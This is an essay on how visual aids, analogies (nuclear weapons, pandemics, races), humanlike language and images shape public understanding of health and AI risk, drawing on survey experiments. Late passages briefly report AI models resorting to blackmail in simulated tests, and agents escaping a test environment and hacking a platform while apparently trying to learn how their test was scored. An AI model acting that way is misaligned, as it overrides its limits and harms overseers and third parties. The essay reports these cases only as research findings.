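
Without visual aids, people often compare the numbers of victims and overlook the sizes of the groups, an error called denominator neglect. Suppose 80 of 800 untreated patients die, and 5 of 100 treated patients. Comparing 80 with 5 makes the treatment seem to cut deaths by a factor of 16, but the death rate only halves, from 10% to 5%. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes research on this error in national samples from the United States and Germany. It also reports that people with little skill with numbers (low numeracy) are more easily swayed by how health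 information is framed.

*Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* summarises evidence that icon arrays often help people understand and remember a risk more accurately than numbers in text alone. Some of that evidence suggests that people with low numeracy benefit most. However, one clinical study found that adding an array made people worse at recalling the exact figures shortly afterwards. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on explaining the risk of broken bones, is more positive and says that the benefits extend to people with very low numeracy and last over time.

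*Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* found little evidence that icon arrays work better than other charts for people with low numeracy. It cites a survey in which people enrolled in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, understood bar graphs better than icon arrays. The studies that favoured arrays mostly compared them with plain numbers, so these findings are compatible. A systematic review cited in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* concluded that arrays and bar graphs both improve understanding and that neither is clearly better.

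Reading pictures of data also takes some skill. The developers of *InformedTogether*, a website that helps patients with severe lung disease plan their care, found that users struggled to interpret its icon array. They cite research showing that such pictures especially help people who are weak with numbers but relatively good with graphs. Design also matters. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey, women preferred an array of 100 human figures and read it correctly more often than the other formats, including one with 100 circles.

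### How many now, and what happens next

An icon array shows a quantity, while the herd immunity simulation and the doubling exercise are meant to correct people's idea of a process. The difference matters most when the quantity is changing. Suppose the city with 100 cases has a million inhabitants. On day 0, an array of 100 figures would have none coloured, because only one person in 10,000 is infected. It would have one on day 21, five on day 27 and ten on day 30. Each array would be accurate to the nearest figure, but people who saw only the arrays would have little reason to prepare during the first three weeks.

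Someone who understood the doubling could work out on day 0 what was coming. They could also work out what would change if the doubling time lengthened to eight days, which an array of current cases can't show. But by day 40 the doubling rule predicts more cases than the city has people. The disease would slow down long before then as fewer people were left to infect, and sooner if people stayed at home.

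The two kinds of picture therefore need different tests. Researchers can test an icon array by asking viewers how large a risk is and which of two risks is larger. To test a picture of a process, they need to ask viewers to predict what would happen in cases the picture did not show, such as a slower disease or a town where most people are already immune.

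## AI compared to nuclear weapons, pandemics and an arms race

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may mean only that it could do as much harm, or they may also mean that it works in a similar way and needs similar controls. The one-sentence statement of May 2023, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared them only by how much harm they could do.

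Some proposals for controlling AI were modeled on nuclear oversight. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. Others used the nuclear comparison to argue for building AI faster. Gibbons relates that in 2024 a commission on relations with China recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, referring to the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2."

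Comparisons of AI to nuclear technology draw on different examples. The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme to build a weapon before an enemy could. The IAEA inspects countries that have agreed to inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants, many of them privately owned, and tries to prevent accidents. So a person who hears that AI is like nuclear technology could conclude that the government should build it quickly, that inspectors should keep track of it, or that companies should prove it is safe before switching it on.

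Private ownership makes AI more comparable to nuclear power plants than to nuclear warheads. Among the 43 works Hatz reviewed, those on domestic safety rules draw on nuclear power and on industries such as aviation. They recommend, for example, that developers show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold and report accidents and near misses. Hatz found these works fairly optimistic about adapting existing rules to AI.

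### The arguments for and against

Some writers still defended the nuclear comparison in 2026. Chakravorti (2026) argued that AI is more like nuclear weapons, which carry systemic risks and require coordination, than like electrification or the Industrial Revolution. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recommended using Cold War thinking to understand the threat.

Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly object to particular inferences drawn from it. Gibbons, quoting two other experts, points out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful throughout the economy. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, rejects the comparison to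 a nuclear attack because its harm is sudden and extreme. It offers nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a nuclear war, as a closer match. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, October 2026) argues that governments should regulate AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

A defender and a critic can both be right, since the comparison supports some conclusions and not others.

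| What people may infer from nuclear weapons | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Building one takes scarce material | Largely, because leading models need many advanced chips |
| Having the plans is not enough to have the weapon | No, because anyone who copies a finished model has the model |
| Governments own them | Mostly not. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two |
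| Peaceful and military uses need different processes | No, because a model that helps design medicines may also help design poisons |
| Tests reveal what a rival has | Only partly, because data centres are visible but a model's abilities are not |
| Inspectors can verify an agreement | Possibly for chips, but much less easily for software |
| Fear of retaliation restrains rivals | Disputed |

### Chips, tests and inspectors

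The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest on scarce materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a leading AI model needs advanced chips, so a government that controls the supply can slow a rival down. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together have more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. However, chips emit no radiation, so a hidden stockpile of them is harder to detect than one of uranium.

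Controlling chips also becomes much less effective once somebody has trained a model. Unlike a warhead, a model's weights can be stolen by copying them, so the owner may never notice the theft. If a company publishes the weights, other people can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. People who infer from nuclear weapons that controlling the material means controlling the weapon will be roughly right about who can build a leading model but wrong about who can use it.

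Nuclear tests did not always reveal a weapons programme, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Negotiators of a test ban therefore had to discuss on-site inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. People who think verification was easy in the nuclear age have misunderstood the source of the analogy, as Gentner's students misunderstood water.

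Daley describes how inspection might work for AI. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint office would compare these with inventories of chips and request access if the two did not match. The records would show the size of a training run, but not what the resulting model could do.

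The main difficulty, familiar to arms inspectors, is that any access that reassures one side can also expose the other side's secrets. Daley thinks AI makes this worse, because better tools for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets. In a more hopeful study included in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argued that the problem could be reduced to a scale that nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Neither view suggests that an "IAEA for AI" could start work immediately, but Baker's gives some reason to keep the comparison.

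### Deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Klyman and Piliero list mutual assured destruction among the features that AI and nuclear weapons share. A 2025 proposal described by Hatz adapts the idea as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." States would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI infrastructure to deter it from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

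Despite the similar name, the two strategies differ in timing. A nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes. It must therefore know how close the rival is, which is hard for outsiders to see, and a false alarm could start a conflict.

Daley's more basic doubt is that a country whose lead in AI could become permanent would have little reason to accept limits or monitoring. Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable. If rivals can always catch up, however, both sides have more to fear from surprise and more to gain from an agreement. Much of the dispute over deterrence therefore depends on how long a lead in AI lasts, which the history of nuclear weapons cannot settle.

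### Learning from a comparison that does not fit

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can guide policy even when the two technologies differ greatly. Researchers borrow terms such as deterrence from the nuclear case and also draw lessons from its failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. One study's conclusion is that an AI agreement that freezes one country's lead will look unfair to everyone else. In another study, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and he warns AI developers against postponing safety research in the belief that they can keep a secret lead.

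The nuclear case can also make bold proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s serious people proposed that nations hand the bomb over to an international body, which makes it harder to dismiss a similar proposal for AI as absurd. Researchers also learn from the difference between the two cases when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Hatz's reply is convincing when applied to people who study both technologies and write down how they differ. It helps much less with a headline or a speech, where people get the comparison without the list of differences.

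### Pandemics and races

Comparing AI to a pandemic can avoid some of the mistakes that come from comparing it to nuclear weapons. A virus crosses borders, copies itself and can kill millions without anyone intending it, so people who think of AI as a pandemic are less likely to assume that a disaster requires a leader to order it. They may also see the value of preparing early. But a virus spreads whether or not people want it, while AI has spread mainly because people find it useful. Epidemics also slow down as people become immune, and harm from AI may not slow down in a similar way.

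A natural virus also has no maker who could decide against releasing it. Klyman and Piliero use a better comparison from the same field, a laboratory that experiments on dangerous pathogens. Such a laboratory has to assess the risks before it begins, and they suggest AI companies do the same. They also mention the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without an inspection agency, as a possible model.

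Describing AI development as a race suggests that it has a finish line and a winner, and that caution only slows the runners down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers cite a race with China as a reason for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules.

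The race metaphor is accurate in that competitors have an incentive to cut corners. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and in which spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. The metaphor also implies a finish line, which is doubtful for the same reason that deterrence is. Unlike in a footrace, the winner could harm everyone by building an AI system that nobody can control.

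Unlike a sprint, an *arms* race has no finish line, and governments have sometimes slowed one by treaty. Someone who pictures an arms race may therefore think of negotiating as well as winning, while winning may seem the only way out to someone who pictures a sprint. Most scholars in Hatz's review reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is not a weapon, but they accept that military AI could start an arms race.

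Describing AI development as a race also leads people to ask who is ahead, as if there were one answer. Three times as many Americans name China as name the United States as the more advanced in developing AI, though many are unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). But American companies lead in AI computing power, with roughly 70% of the world's total to Chinese companies' 10% or so, according to Colin Kahl's essay *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs.

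### How historical analogies affect opinion

The best experimental evidence on comparisons like these comes from foreign policy. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three survey experiments with a total of 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response to it. In some versions, the president justified the response with a historical analogy. In the first two experiments, the control group read about the same response with no justification.

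| Crisis | President's response | Analogy | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | Strong military response | Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia | Yes |
| China builds a base in Panama | Naval blockade | Cuban Missile Crisis | Yes |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar | Military intervention | Bosnian War | Yes |
| Nuclear crisis with Iran | Limited strike instead of regime change | Vietnam War or Philippine–American War | No |

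On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and the share who thought the policy would succeed by 7.8 points. Favourable judgements of the president's qualities, such as competence and intelligence, rose the most, by 14.2 points. Analogies may therefore persuade partly by making the speaker seem knowledgeable.

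The third experiment tested whether history persuades people better than other reasons do. It repeated the Taiwan crisis, but in some versions the president based the same prediction, that China would go on to seize more land, on a gut feeling or the advice of government experts. The Munich analogy worked better than the gut feeling, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in thirty. It worked no better than the expert advice. Much of the 7.4-point effect may therefore come from giving any respectable reason, historical or not.

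Blair and colleagues suggest that the Vietnam and Philippine analogies failed because they argued against regime change without directly supporting the limited strike. If that is right, a general comparison between AI and the bomb may do little to build support for any particular policy, because it can be used to argue for a crash programme as well as a ban. This is a guess from one pair of weak results. The experiments also compared one crisis with another, which is easier to follow than a comparison between software and a bomb. Because no answer about the best strategy was right or wrong, they show that analogies can persuade people but not that analogies inform them.

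### The arms-race experiment and what followed

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race in a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. One article urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another, which quoted Elon Musk, warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

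Everyone then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, even if the United States lost some of its advantages. Only the Musk article clearly changed views on military investment, lowering agreement by 27%. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation.

The Hawking article gave the same warning of war and had no clear effect, so that warning cannot be the whole explanation. The speaker or the wording may have mattered. Testing three articles on two policies also meant six comparisons, any of which could have shown an effect by chance. Every participant, including those in the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested messages about a race, but not the effect of calling the competition a race.

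Participants did not seem to feel the conflict between investing and cooperating that the race picture implies. Their support for one policy was almost unrelated to their support for the other, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that the correlation was only slightly stronger, −0.12, among those who had read the Musk article. On average, participants weakly favoured both policies.

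The same survey found that public opinion at the time was far from the ranking in the 2023 statement. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks, with higher numbers meaning a worse impact.

| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

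AI tied for the lowest likelihood of all 15 risks and had the second-lowest impact. These answers predate both COVID-19 and ChatGPT, so they serve only as a baseline. The question also covered all harmful consequences of AI, while the statement concerned extinction.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the nuclear comparison on its own, by randomly assigning some people to read it and others to read the same facts without it. The doomsday packet in the study of humanlike language mentions nuclear weapons, but it also contains much other alarming material. For now, claims that the comparison frightens people or persuades them to support regulation rest on indirect evidence.

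Some of that evidence concerns which messages people find compelling. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether any of them changed a belief. Also, a message about weapons of mass destruction does not necessarily compare AI to them.

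Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that nuclear war is easier to imagine than an AI catastrophe because people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. Millions of viewers of the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war, also remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Comparing AI to the bomb could make an AI catastrophe somewhat easier to imagine. But people would picture a sudden blast, the image that CISAC considers misleading.

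The 2023 statement also relied on the authority of its signatories, which may not persuade everyone. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Here too, participants supported the six policies tested whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

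A small pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had about half of its 42 participants imagine being an American president whose advisers recommend attacking China to stop a runaway AI system. Those participants rated future cooperation between the two countries as more likely than the other participants did, by 5 to 9 percentage points on four questions, and 38% of them authorised the attack. All the participants came from a chat group of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a regular topic. The sample is so small that the result is only a reason to run a larger study.

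Polls give little sign that talk of a race has turned Americans against regulation. Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But the 1,741 registered voters surveyed for Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) preferred rules even at the risk of losing that lead. As in the 2019 survey, many people apparently want the country to lead in AI while being careful with it.

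People who fear AI more do not always want more restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries and found that those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This is only a correlation, and some people may call AI risky simply because they think it is powerful. Still, someone who becomes convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons may want their own country to get it first.

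## Humanlike language and robot pictures of AI

People can form a picture of AI without an explicit comparison. An article may mention in passing that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides," next to a photograph of a robot. Critics call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human abilities or feelings to something that isn't human. They worry that such words and images lead people to misjudge what AI can do.

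The linguist Emily Bender has criticised the use of "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because the word may suggest that software perceives things. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), humanlike framing may lead users to give AI more authority or affection than it deserves, and institutions to lose sight of the people who design and deploy it. The overview also calls for more research on whether such framing contributes to fears about future AI. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that films and science fiction distract the public from what AI can currently do.

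Some humanlike words give readers an accurate idea of what an AI system did. Some systems now carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step, so a person who reads that a system "decided" to search the web will often be right to conclude that nobody told it to. But that person would have no good reason to conclude that the system enjoyed the search.

### The comparisons people already make

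When asked what AI is like, most Americans name something other than a robot. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" in 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the nearly 12,000 usable answers into 20 common metaphors, partly by software and partly by hand. The table shows ten of these metaphors.

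| AI is like a… | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34%. A program counted a metaphor as humanlike if "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it." "AI is a teacher" passes this test, but someone who writes it may mean only that AI explains things well. The rise is therefore better evidence of a change in how people talk about AI than of a change in what they believe about it.

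People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, the date and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and scores for each metaphor's warmth, competence and human likeness explained a further 6%.

Cheng and colleagues warn that these are only correlations. Each person answered once, so the survey cannot show whether the metaphor or the trust came first. An illustrator who already distrusts AI companies may call AI a thief for that reason. The metaphor question also came before the questions on trust, so thinking of a metaphor may have affected the later answers.

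The survey gives little support to the idea that people trust AI more when they see it as human. Older people used more humanlike metaphors than younger people and trusted AI more, but women used more humanlike metaphors than men and trusted it less. A humanlike metaphor can compare AI to a thief as well as a teacher, so it doesn't necessarily express trust.

### Testing humanlike words

Between January and May 2026, Betty Li Hou and colleagues tested whether wording alone changes people's views of AI. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and gave each one seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some people read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others read about recommendation systems, which suggest products and videos. Each set of articles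 came in two versions that gave the same facts in different words.

| Humanlike version | Plain version |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| "Smart engines" that make predictions | "Complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions |
| The systems influence what people buy | Companies use the systems to influence what people buy |

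The plain version replaced verbs that people associate with human activity, or presented the AI as a tool that someone uses. A reading test after each article screened out people who had not read it properly, leaving 718 people in these four groups and 97 in a fifth group that read about AI's dangers. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

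An ordinary significance test cannot tell "no effect" from "not enough data." Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(results, if the wording has no effect) / P(results, if the wording has an effect)

For views of AI's impact on society, the factor was 8.2, so the results were about eight times as probable if wording made no difference as if it did. The researchers treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence of no effect and one between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. With both kinds of AI combined, 12 of the 13 comparisons had a factor above 3. The exception, on whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, was inconclusive.

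The calculation depends on how large an effect the second hypothesis predicts. Hou and colleagues assumed that a typical effect would be about an eighth of the width of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. That is large for a change of a few verbs, since explicit headlines about human extinction moved Hoes and Gilardi's participants by less than 0.3 points. When the researchers halved the assumed effect, the number of comparisons that favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1 fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. None switched to favouring an effect. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of wording, but much weaker evidence against an effect of a tenth of a point.

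Its authors similarly note that a small effect could matter if millions of people met humanlike language every day for years, which a single session cannot test. Their participants were also English speakers from an online panel, younger than the population as a whole. Another possible weakness is that the plain version still contained some humanlike language. In the reading test on language models, one correct answer credited OpenAI's models with an "in-depth reasoning process."

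An earlier experiment had a similar result for trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people a humanlike or a plain description of one of two invented AI products. Overall, people were no more likely to trust a product described in humanlike terms, although the answers varied with the product and the kind of humanlike wording. Both results are consistent with the meta-analysis of political metaphors, in which changing only the words had an average effect close to zero.

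The critics worry that people misunderstand AI, and neither experiment fully tests this. A person could finish the humanlike packet believing that a chatbot knows when it is wrong, and none of the five groups of questions would reveal that belief.

### What the articles about danger changed

A single sitting changed some opinions in the fifth group. These 97 people read excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. On five-point scales, their average view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The Bayes factors in favour of a real change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed.

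Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers only with its own answers from before reading, which is a problem where the questions changed. Before reading, for example, people judged whether AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged a much bolder statement, that humans might be unable to turn off an advanced AI. Average agreement on loss of control fell by 0.14 points in the danger group, and the Bayes factor was inconclusive.

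The other four groups answered the same questions, so they can serve as a rough control.

| Average change after reading | Danger articles | The other four packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans could lose control | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

By this measure, the danger articles lowered confidence in safety testing by about half a point, a larger drop than the before-and-after figure. They may also have made people more worried about losing control, since agreement fell least among people who read them. The paper does not test this comparison, and the gap in the last row is small compared with some of the packets.

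These articles contained new information, so readers may have been sensible to change their minds. For example, someone who learns that several companies' models attempted blackmail in simulations has a reason to be less confident about testing.

The danger group also used more humanlike language when describing a chatbot conversation afterwards. The paper calls the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is below the paper's own threshold.

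### Saying outright that an AI acts on its own

A writer can also say outright that an AI has human qualities, rather than imply it with a verb. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested the effects of such claims in four experiments on 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In the first experiment, one group read that Corion could switch itself on and had abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other group read that Corion could not do these things.

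People believed what they read. Those who read about the independent Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 in the other group. They also considered AI in general more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but were no more in favour of banning advanced kinds of AI. The two later experiments that varied Corion's independence showed the same pattern.

In the first experiment, people also drew an inference that the text did not justify. The description was about Corion's independence, but people who read that it was independent rated its capacity for feelings such as pain about 30 points higher than the others did. In the third and fourth experiments, the description also said whether Corion could feel anything, and independence then had very little effect on this rating. Writers describing an AI agent's actions can apparently prevent much of this mistake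 by adding that acting independently does not require feelings, although nobody in these experiments read that exact sentence.

When Pauketat and colleagues told people that Corion did have feelings, support for bans rose in the second experiment, fell in the third and did not change in the fourth, which was the largest.

### Robots beside the text

The best test of robot pictures is from March 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans and randomly varied both the text and the images each person saw. Some people read a prediction that AI would improve lives and solve problems, some read a warning that it could end humanity (the "Pandora's box" frame), and others read both or neither. The images showed virtual assistants (an Amazon speaker and Apple's Siri logo),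 two friendly-looking real robots, or villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. A fourth group saw no images.

Participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where higher numbers mean more support for AI. The images had no clear effect by themselves. The texts had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the warning, though neither differed clearly from the average of 2.50 among people who read no extra text.

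The images did matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful text appeared with the virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the warning appeared with the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed the text to know what to conclude from a picture of a robot.

That explanation is plausible, but the half-point gap exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest of 16 groups with the lowest. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points. The overall interaction was statistically significant but small, and only some earlier studies of climate images had found such combined effects.

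Everyone in the experiment, including people who saw no pictures, also read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves," so a picture of a robot may have added little. Participants answered questions only about support, so the experiment cannot show whether film robots gave them false ideas about what AI looks like or how it might cause harm. This missing evidence also matters for drawings such as the masked monster, which people often see with a caption describing what to fear.

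### Frightening, hopeful and vivid messages

The content and tone of a whole message may have larger effects than single words or pictures. In one survey experiment, 1,200 Americans either read nothing or read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one focused on promising ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most: 9% of its readers rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

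All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. The hopeful article apparently made up for causing less fear by convincing people that regulation could work. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The experiment used only one article for each tone and tested many outcomes without firm predictions, so these contrasts need to be replicated. Still, they suggest that the most alarming message does not necessarily win the most support for a particular policy.

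*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a student project, led by Tabi Ward, that compared stories about an individual victim with stories that gave the scale of the problem. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it by only 0.06 points more.

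People found the individual stories more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for almost all of the difference in concern. This doesn't prove that vividness caused the difference, because people who were already more concerned may have found the stories more vivid. The result is also a reason for caution about individual stories, because they leave out how many other victims there are, and the version that included this information caused slightly less concern.

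Stories can also broaden people's ideas about what might go wrong. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, 79% of answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service and loss of privacy. Answers were more varied among people who read stories, and most varied among those who also discussed them.

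The researchers measured this variety with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers of type i. 2^H is the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy.

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.33 | 5 |
| Read stories | 2.93 | 8 |
| Read and discussed stories | 3.70 | 13 |

Asking people to list AI's possible harms comes closer to testing their understanding than asking how worried they are, because it records what they can think of. But it does not show whether they can tell likely harms from unlikely ones, and someone who had watched many films about AI might also produce a long list.

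### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine dangers outside their experience. In their message test, extinction ranked last of six themes overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public.

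An unpopular message can still change beliefs. The danger articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment and the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's both did so, even though they dealt with the theme that ranked last. People may dislike a message because it is frightening or remote and still take in its content.

Critics also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this and found no consistent sign of it. In their second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. People considered present harms more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read. *Anthropomorphism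 in the age of Large Language Models* points out that this evidence concerns individual readers and leaves open whether such stories affect what regulators and funders pay attention to.

### A real incident and the films it recalled

A real event may do more than any choice of tone to make a catastrophe seem plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups the consultancy ran with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The first script relied on the warnings from AI company leaders that had left conservatives unconvinced.

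For the second round, the consultants replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's AI had escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect and made future dangers seem real.

The groups had no control condition, and the consultants had also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for instance replacing the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising. The summary gives no figures for the change in opinion. An experiment that randomly assigned people to read about either the incident or the leaders' warnings could show how much the incident contributed.

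Participants in the second round also brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so the incident alone may not have brought these films to mind. Films give people a ready-made story about losing control of a machine, which may be why the danger became easier to imagine. They also give the machine a motive, which in *Terminator* is to destroy humanity. The independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that the agents behind the real break-in seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. People who expect a hostile machine may not recognise the danger from one that causes harm in pursuit of a good score. Engagious recorded which films came to mind, but not what participants thought the AI had been trying to do.

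## Four drawings used to explain AI risk

Like a film, a drawing can make a machine seem to have a hidden motive. One well-known cartoon shows AI as a monster holding up a smiling mask. Three other drawings often used to explain AI risk are a ladder of intelligence, a clock close to midnight and a row of Swiss cheese slices. Each of the four illustrates a reasonable point, but the features that illustrate it can also mislead viewers.

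| Drawing | What the parts stand for | True point | False inference it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | Monster: a language model trained on raw text. Mask: the friendly manner that later training adds | A chatbot's manner is a poor guide to everything the model can do | One hidden self, with its own wishes, sits behind the mask |
| Ladder | Rungs: animals, people, then AI. Height: intelligence | Human ability need not be the upper limit | Intelligence is a single quantity |
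| Clock | Midnight: catastrophe. Hands: experts' judgement of the danger | The danger is serious and changes over time | Time is running out at a known rate |
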